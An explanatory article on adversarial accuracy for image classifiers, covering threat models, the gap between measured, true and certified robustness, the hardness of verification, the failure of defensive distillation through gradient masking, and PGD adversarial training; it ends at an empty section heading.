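# Adversarial accuracy and what it means to call a classifier robust

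## What adversarial accuracy measures

Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly after an adversary has altered them to make it fail. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or emails, into a fixed list of classes. Developers normally judge it by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered test inputs. The two numbers can differ greatly. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call a classifier adversarially robust when it keeps its accuracy on such inputs. More than 3,000 papers on the subject had appeared by 2021, according to *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, which set up a public ranking of robust image classifiers.

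The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot tell the altered copy from the original. But according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), GoogLeNet, a neural network for classifying images, labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

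One such picture proves that the classifier can fail. Reporting failures as a percentage also requires specifying what the adversary may do, because the percentage depends on it.

### Threat models and perturbation sets

A threat model specifies what the adversary wants, what it knows and what it may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as part of any robustness claim, because without one nobody can say what result would refute the claim.

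An adversary may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake. Attacks also differ in the knowledge they require. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the adversary knows exactly how the defense works. This is an old rule in cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret.

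The adversary's changes need a limit. Without one, the test would be trivial, because the adversary could replace the panda with a real gibbon. An input's perturbation set contains every altered version that the adversary may use. For images, researchers usually define this set by distance from the original.

The standard dataset for such tests is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 color images in ten classes, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An l∞ bound of ε means that no number may change by more than ε. The usual choice is ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the full range. An l2 bound instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root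 of the sum of all 3,072 squared changes. The usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

Neither set contains the other, so a score under one bound can't be read as a score under the other. Under the l2 bound, the adversary can change a single color value by 0.5, half its range, which the l∞ bound forbids. Under the l∞ bound, the adversary can change all 3,072 values by 8/255 at once, for a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit.

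Croce and colleagues take the bound of 8/255 from earlier work, assuming that changes this small don't alter the correct label. Much larger bounds would make the test absurd. Carlini and colleagues point out that l∞ changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, and that a bound of 0.5 lets the adversary turn any image plain gray, so that nobody could do better than guess. They also concede that such bounds match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect them. They defend the practice on the grounds that a classifier that fails under a small l∞ or l2 bound will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too. That seems right, but a classifier that passes the test may still fail in those conditions.

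### True, measured and certified accuracy

Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its correct label and S(x) for the perturbation set of x. True adversarial accuracy is the probability, over inputs drawn from the test distribution, that the classifier is right everywhere in the set:

true = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x) ]

An attack is a procedure that takes x and y and returns one candidate from S(x). Call that candidate A(x). Measured adversarial accuracy is the probability that the classifier gets this one candidate right:

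measured = P[ f(A(x)) = y ]

The two definitions differ only in whether the classifier must be correct on every x′ or on one x′, but papers use the same terms for both. Croce and colleagues define "robust accuracy" over all permitted changes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the score under one fixed attack, and most published figures are scores of this kind.

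The measured value is never lower than the true value on the same inputs. If the classifier is right on every member of S(x), it is right on A(x), which is one of those members, so every input that counts toward the true value also counts toward the measured value. The measured value is higher than the true value when, for at least one input, S(x) contains adversarial examples but the attack finds none.

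Certified accuracy approaches the true value from below. It is the share of inputs for which somebody has a proof that no member of S(x) changes the correct answer. A correct proof puts the input in the true count, but some inputs may be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Hence, for the same classifier, inputs and perturbation set:

certified ≤ true ≤ measured

Clean accuracy is at least as high as all three if the tester counts an image as an error whenever the classifier gets the unaltered version wrong, because the unaltered image belongs to its own perturbation set.

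Two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 show how tight or loose these bounds can be. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one network to withstand attacks, then used it as the teacher for a second network designed so that its robustness could be proved. They tested both with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Network | Certified | Measured | Clean |
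|---|---|---|---|
| Provable student | 35.84% | 36.69% | 53.69% |
| Teacher | about 0% | 41.99% | 73.55% |

For the student, the true value on these images lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so it is effectively known. For the teacher, it lies between roughly zero and 41.99%. The lower bound is roughly zero because the proof software failed on each of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds, so it is not evidence that the teacher is fragile. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, and most people in the field would probably expect this, but these numbers do not establish it.

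### Combining attacks image by image

Testers usually run more than one attack, and the measured accuracy depends on how they combine the results. Suppose a classifier gets ten unaltered images right. Attack A succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B succeeds on images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack leaves seven of the ten correct, so a report that lists the attacks separately, or quotes the worse of the two, gives 70%. But an adversary can use A on image 1 and B on image 5. If an image counts as misclassified when either attack succeeds, only images 6 to 10 remain correct, and the measured accuracy is 50%.

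If a classifier has 70% accuracy on ten images under each of two attacks, its combined accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if both attacks break the same three images, down to 40%, if they break different ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result over all attacks for each image, then averaging over the images. They add that in practice accuracy under the single worst attack is often very close to this figure. The combined figure is still the right one to report, because it is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy that the attacks support. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one attack from different random starting points. Durgule ran an attack three times on each image and counted the image as lost if any run succeeded.

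Adding an attack can only lower the combined score or leave it unchanged. Neither result shows how much further other attacks could lower it.

### A classifier whose true value is computable

A linear classifier requires no search. It multiplies each number in the input x by a fixed weight from a list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin is y(w·x + b), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The margin is positive when the answer is right.

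Suppose the adversary adds a change δ to the input, with no entry of δ larger than ε in size. The new margin is

y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

and the adversary wants the second term as negative as possible. Each entry of δ contributes separately, so the best choice is to push every entry the full distance ε in whichever direction hurts. An entry with weight wᵢ then lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, and the total damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No permitted change can do worse. The answer is therefore safe exactly when

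y(w·x + b) > ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With w = (2, −1, 3), b = 0 and ε = 0.1, the absolute weights add up to 6, so an input is safe when its margin exceeds 0.6. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), with correct label +1, has a margin of 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1 and is safe. The input (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), also labeled +1, has a margin of 0.5 and is unsafe. Its worst neighbor, (0.2, 0.5, 0), scores 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1 and is misclassified. The classifier's true adversarial accuracy on a test set is the fraction of inputs with margins above 0.6.

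The second input also shows how a weak search can overstate robustness. A random change within the bound, unlike the worst one, has only a 1 in 288 chance of flipping the answer, so a tester who tried ten random changes would almost certainly have recorded that input as robust.

The gap between the effects of random and deliberate changes widens with the number of inputs. Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, all of the same size m. At ε = 8/255, the adversary can shift the weighted sum of the inputs by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. Random noise within the same bound mostly cancels out and typically shifts the sum by about 1m. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples generally in this way, as many changes, each too small to notice, that all line up with the weights and add up to a large one.

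They turned the idea into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. A neural network has no single weight for each pixel value, but it has a gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to each pixel value would raise the loss (the number that training tries to make small). FGSM takes only the sign of each entry and moves the full distance ε in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

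FGSM is exact on a linear classifier because the slope is the same everywhere, so the step lands on the worst point of the set. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM at ε = 0.25. Because the attack is exact here, the model's true adversarial accuracy on those images is 1%.

On a deep network, FGSM may not find the worst perturbation, because the gradient changes along the step. In the same study, FGSM at ε = 0.25 drove a deeper network to 89.4% errors on handwritten digits, so that network's true adversarial accuracy is at most 10.6%. Later attacks such as PGD (projected gradient descent) take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, because it was meant to illustrate the linear explanation and many defenses stop it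 almost completely while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

### Why nobody computes the true value for large networks

Most image classifiers use units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged (on) and turn negative ones into zero (off). If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear function, and finding the worst input would be easy. But each unit doubles the number of possible on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (2017), an early verification method, handled networks of 300 ReLUs intended for use aboard aircraft, which allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of those patterns never occur, and good software rules out large groups at once, but no known method avoids an exponential search in every case.

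*Reluplex* proves that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, and an NP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Computer scientists know no fast algorithm for such problems and widely believe that none exists. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, show that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within an l∞ bound of a given input is also NP-complete. Proving that it has none is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers are easy to check.

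Encoding a logic puzzle in a network shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle is a list of m clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. This problem is NP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds a small ReLU network with one input per variable. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Any in-between input gives an output no higher than that of the 0-or-1 input it rounds to, and when every input is one half, the output is zero. A classifier built on this network answers "yes" when the output exceeds m − ½ and "no" otherwise. If an attack starts with every input at one half and can change each by up to one half, the starting answer is "no" and the perturbation set contains every possible solution to the puzzle. An adversarial example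 therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast and exact attack on all ReLU classifiers would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

Training a robust classifier is harder still. An attacker needs only one altered input that the classifier gets wrong, while a defender needs parameters that make the classifier get every altered input right. This "for every" requirement moves the problem up a level in the polynomial hierarchy. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such parameters is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even when the classifier only has to be robust on a single input. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are believed to be hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defenses.

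The hardness theorems concern the worst case. They rely on networks built to encode logic puzzles, and nobody trains networks like that. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge this and argue that similar gaps elsewhere in computer science have tended to matter in practice. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proves, under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, that no exact verifier becomes fast on all networks when a little random noise is added to every weight. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on perfectly aligned weights. He does not claim that ordinary trained networks are hard to verify, and how hard they are remains an open question. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification is still difficult beyond a few million neurons.

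Ordinary attacks do fairly well when their results can be checked against exact answers. Marro and Lombardi took small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 images, computed the exact distance from each input to the nearest input that the network labels differently, and compared it with the shortest distance found by any of seven attacks. The attacks overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. An overestimate changes the score only for images where ε falls between the exact distance and the one the attacks found, so measured accuracy would have been close to true accuracy for these networks. But the networks were small, and nobody had designed them to frustrate the attacks.

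### How many images a score needs

A published adversarial accuracy is an estimate from a sample of images, so it has sampling error. If a classifier stays correct under attack on a fraction p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score near 50%, this is 5 percentage points with 100 images and half a point with 10,000. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so it runs from roughly 40% to 60% with 100 images and from 49% to 51% with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

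Strong attacks are slow, so researchers may test on only a small subset of images. With 100 images per defense, scores of 52% and 47% do not show which defense is better. Even if an attack breaks none of the 100 images, it could still break as many as 3% of images in general.

Certificates have the same limitation. Carlini and colleagues note that a proof covers only the images it was run on. Because sampling error can go in either direction, a score measured on 100 images can be below the true value for the whole test distribution, even though it can never be below the true value for those 100.

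Testing on more images shrinks this error toward zero, but it doesn't reduce the error from a weak attack, which always makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Running a weak attack on 10,000 images gives a very precise estimate of accuracy against that attack, rather than accuracy against the worst-case perturbations.

### What "robust" asserts

Calling a classifier robust on one CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 is a claim about every image in the perturbation set. Each of the 3,072 color values can take up to 17 levels within the bound, so the set contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, distinct images. A thorough attack may take only a thousand steps through this set. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

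One adversarial example is conclusive evidence against the claim, and anyone who has it can check it by running the classifier. A failed attack is inconclusive because the score is the same whether the set contains no adversarial example or the attack missed one. For example, the teacher network that Melis and colleagues tested misclassified about 26 of every 100 images before anyone altered them. AutoAttack broke about 32 more, leaving 42 correctly classified. A better attack could reduce that number, but no later work can increase it.

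## Defensive distillation: a high score that a better loss function erased

Defensive distillation is a well-known case of a failed attack being mistaken for robustness. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed this training method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. In their tests, it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from about 96% to under 1%. Less than a year later, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner fooled networks trained this way almost every time. Their attack differed mainly in the quantity it optimized.

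### How the defense works

A neural network classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit. A final layer, the softmax, turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [ exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T) ]

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Logits of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2% at temperature 1, and 34.5%, 33.1% and 32.4% at temperature 100. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order, so the classifier picks the same label at any temperature.

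Distillation was originally a way to compress a network, by training a small one on the probabilities that a large one produces. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defense:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
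3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

They reasoned that ordinary labels push a network toward overconfident answers, while soft labels carry information about which classes resemble each other. The second network should then be smoother, so that small changes to the pixels change its output less. Most attacks use derivatives of the output to decide which pixels to change, so smaller derivatives should make attacks harder.

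### The reported scores

The test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA computes how each input value affects each class, ranks the values by how much they would help a chosen wrong class, sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value and repeats. Papernot and colleagues limited it to 112 changed values per image. That is 14% of the 784 gray pixels in an image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and under 4% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes, for 900 attempts per network.

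| JSMA success rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. A second attack seemed to confirm the result. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) ran FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, on all 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. Distillation cut its success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

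The JSMA rates are calculated per attempt, which makes the defense look a little stronger than it is against an adversary who will accept any wrong answer and so needs only one success per image. On CIFAR-10, 5.11% of 900 attempts is 46 successes, which could have fallen on anywhere from 6 to 46 of the 100 images. But this matters much less than why the attacks failed.

### Why the attacks failed

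Training at temperature 100 divides every logit by 100 before the softmax. The network therefore has to learn logits of 600, 200 and 0 to produce the confident probabilities that an ordinary network gets from logits of 6, 2 and 0. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) and found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

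At temperature 1 these logits are no longer scaled down, so the second class trails by 400 and its probability is about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Papernot and colleagues computed in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or e⁻¹⁰³. Once the top logit leads a rival by more than about 103, the rival's probability rounds to zero, and the softmax is said to saturate.

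The gradient then disappears too. Gradient attacks usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for the correct class y. At temperature 1 its derivative with respect to the input x is

Σ pᵢ · ∂(zᵢ − z_y)/∂x, summed over the wrong classes i

The derivatives of the logits still show which pixels to change. But the formula multiplies each one by the probability of a wrong class, and if all those probabilities are zero, so is the sum. FGSM then takes the sign of zero and returns the original image. The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues ran on distilled networks used derivatives of the softmax probabilities, which contain the same factors and also become zero.

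The original JSMA used the logits directly and failed on distilled networks for a different reason. It gives equal weight to raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 and lowering the leading class's logit from 10 to 0, although only the second change matters to the prediction. Carlini and Wagner explain that larger logits make this flaw worse.

Papernot and colleagues had seen the vanishing gradients and took them as a sign of smoothness, which they counted in the defense's favor. On 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average gradient of the network distilled at T = 100 was below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They supported their interpretation with a derivation meant to show that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature always shrinks the derivatives, but this is not true in general. With two classes, the derivative of a probability is proportional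 to p(1 − p)/T. If the logits differ by 10, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 increases this factor from 0.000045 to 0.0025, making the derivative about 55 times larger. They also assumed that the smoothness learned at high temperature would remain when the temperature was set back to 1, but called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

The temperature at test time can't affect true adversarial accuracy at all. A distilled network gives every image the same label at temperature 1 as at temperature 100, so the two versions have exactly the same adversarial examples. They differ only in whether an attacker can compute a useful gradient. This is gradient masking: the model's gradients are useless to an attacker while the adversarial examples remain. (Saturation is one cause, and later defenses masked gradients in other ways.)

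### Attacking the logits

Carlini and Wagner's first repair was to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this and two small changes to how JSMA picks pixels, they made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of MNIST images at T = 100. They changed 36.4 pixels on average, well under the original limit of 112. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they concede the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

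Their second attack removed the softmax from the problem. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change δ that puts an image into a target class t. The l2 version minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change and

f(x′) = max( largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ )

With κ = 0, f is the largest logit minus the target class's logit, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. For the logits 600, 200 and 0, with the second class as target, f is 400. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, and it isn't multiplied by a probability that could be zero. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes this gradient 100 times longer but doesn't change its direction.

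The constant c sets the weight given to changing the label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the image stays as it was, and if it is too large, the changes are bigger than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner search for a good value for each image. They also write each pixel as a tanh function of a new variable, which keeps it within the valid range without clipping. Even on an undefended MNIST network, the same search needed changes about a quarter larger when it used cross-entropy instead of the logit gap.

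Against networks distilled at T = 100, the attack reached its target on every image, as did variants for the l∞ distance and for the number of changed pixels. The 100% figure means less than it seems to, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was. The sizes of the changes are more informative. These are averages for a randomly chosen target class:

| Average change needed | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
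|---|---|---|
| l2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| l∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Pixels changed, MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That seems right for MNIST, where they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average l2 change. It is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the l2 and l∞ changes grew by about 80%. But the average l∞ change was still only 0.023, which is less than six brightness steps out of 255 and within the bound of 8/255 that later became usual. The gain on CIFAR-10 was therefore much smaller than the fall in attack success rate from 87.89% to 5.11% had suggested.

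Dividing the logits by T should have made FGSM work again too, but the attack still failed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner write that they do not know why. So saturation helps explain why FGSM first failed, but it may not be the only reason.

### Evidence that needs no gradient from the defended network

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. An attacker can therefore fool a distilled network without using its gradients, by attacking a different network instead. Papernot, McDaniel and others did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term "gradient masking". They trained a substitute network on labels obtained from the distilled one and ran FGSM on the substitute. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at training temperatures of 5, 10 and 100,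 while running FGSM directly on the distilled network failed.

Carlini and Wagner also used transfer, by adjusting the constant κ in their loss. A larger κ requires the target class to win by a wider margin on the network used to create the example, which makes the example more likely to fool another network. Nearly all the examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ of about 20, while transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% at κ = 40.

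An attack that sees only the predicted label gives the cleanest comparison, because inflated logits cannot affect it. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise. It takes small random steps toward the original image and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. This is slow (about 1.2 million queries per image on one large network), but it needs no derivatives. On MNIST, the median squared change was 0.0036 for an ordinary network and 0.0042 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.0000056 for the ordinary network and 0.000013 for the distilled one, an increase of about 1.5 times in distance. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar. Carlini and Wagner also found a rise, so distillation may have helped a little on CIFAR-10,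 though both groups used the same training code.

### What the original tests supported

Papernot and colleagues could fairly have concluded that distillation lowered clean accuracy only slightly, and that JSMA, applied to softmax probabilities and limited to 112 changed values, reached its target class in 0.45% of attempts on their MNIST network and 5.11% on their CIFAR-10 network. Nobody has overturned those measurements, but they cover only one attack, so they give only an upper bound on the networks' robustness.

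The paper also claimed that distillation at T = 20 raised the robustness of the MNIST network from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79%. It defined robustness as the average smallest change that alters the label, and estimated it from the changes that JSMA found. But JSMA stopped after changing 112 pixels, or 14.3%, so the higher figure probably reflects little more than that limit. On a network distilled at T = 100, Carlini and Wagner needed to change an average of 10 pixels, or 1.3%, to reach the easiest wrong class.

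Papernot and colleagues warned that other attacks might succeed, and named several, but thought distillation would probably help against those too. They saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defense, but dividing by T turned out to be one. Their own results contained a hint of this. Distillation at T = 1 gave almost no protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, so the soft labels alone contributed very little. They could easily have checked by running JSMA with the temperature left at 100, since any adversarial example it found would also have worked at temperature 1.

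Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who sees an attack fail to find out why. Two of the defense's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, soon acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers can evade the original method, and agreed that gradient masking was a cause. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. They tested it with direct attacks and with examples transferred from substitute networks. The two kinds of attack gave comparable results on MNIST, which is some evidence against masking, but Papernot and McDaniel describe the evaluation as preliminary.

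### Saturation in other models

A network can learn large logits without distillation. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that many images on which attacks such as FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸, caused by a large gap between the top two logits. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in language classifiers, where training that badly miscalibrates a model's confidence, deliberately or by accident, can make the model look robust until the attacker adjusts the temperature.

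The Carlini-Wagner loss does not fully solve the problem. According to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), its value still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem with cross-entropy both to numbers too small to store and to ordinary rounding. Rounding causes errors at much smaller gaps between logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, if the top logit exceeds its only serious rival by 17, the top probability rounds to exactly 1. The paper proposes dividing the logits by the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy, then multiplying by a constant chosen to keep the numerical error small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10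 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, this loss produced stronger attacks than either plain cross-entropy or the Carlini-Wagner loss.

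## Adversarial training: a claim that has largely held

Adversarial training means attacking the training images and teaching the network to label the altered versions correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM, their one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack, then released two trained networks and invited other researchers to break them. Over the following years, attackers lowered one network's score by 1.6 percentage points and the other's by 3.

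### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues minimize the average of the worst loss in each image's perturbation set instead:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the altered image with the highest loss, and the outer minimization is the defender's problem. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

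An exact solution to the inner problem could prove that the classifier is right on every input in S(x). If the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so a maximum loss below that threshold would rule out errors anywhere in the set. But no known method computes that maximum efficiently for every large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest.

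### How PGD works

PGD starts from a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the set to the nearest point inside it. For an l∞ bound, this means clipping each value to its allowed range. Suppose a color value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the bound is 8, so the adversary may use values from 92 to 108. If the random start sets the value to 105 and the gradient stays positive, two steps of size 2 take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection moves it back to 108. The attack computes a new gradient after each step, so the value can also go back down. Testers often repeat the attack from several random starts, called restarts.

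The training loop puts PGD inside ordinary training:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image, from a new random start, against the network's current parameters.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images and adjust the parameters to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

The third step treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which altered images have the highest loss. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring that effect when the loss is smooth and the inner maximization is solved exactly. But ReLUs make the loss non-smooth, and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

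Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per batch, as on CIFAR-10, takes about eight gradient computations per update instead of one. It also needs bigger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of that size could learn the digits in ordinary training.

### The original scores

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
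|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training number of steps | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |

For comparison, FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

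These scores could still have been badly wrong, as the distillation scores were. PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, and a much higher one might lie elsewhere in the set. To look for one, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the set, but at very similar losses, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

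This is good evidence against a higher maximum that is easy to reach. If one start in 1,000 led to such a maximum, 100,000 runs would almost certainly have found it. If only one in 33,000 did, the runs would have had about a 5% chance of missing it, and a higher chance if such starts were rarer still. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima may exist. Small differences in loss can also change the predicted label. On MNIST, using 20 runs of 100 steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

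### What happens with a weaker training attack

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on FGSM examples. At large ε, these networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but were not robust to PGD. Researchers kept working on one-step training because it takes much less computation. It can work well for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

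*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records such a failure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while accuracy under the FGSM attack used in training stayed high. Pan then repeated the training, saving the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack's direction mostly agreed with PGD's before the collapse (cosine 0.82) but was unrelated to it afterwards (0.00).

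This is gradient masking again, but here training produced it without anyone changing a temperature. A tester using a weak attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more robust, because accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse.

Pan's explanation is that the training loss barely pushes the network back toward its earlier, robust parameters. Along a straight line from a running average of the parameters to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness to ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%. The running average stayed robust throughout. Pan therefore resets the network to this average whenever the network's PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far. In an improved one-step method, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where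 the average eventually drifts too.

Training on adversarial examples is not enough by itself. The attack must approximate the inner maximum reasonably well throughout training, and checking this requires a stronger attack than the one used to train.

### The public challenges

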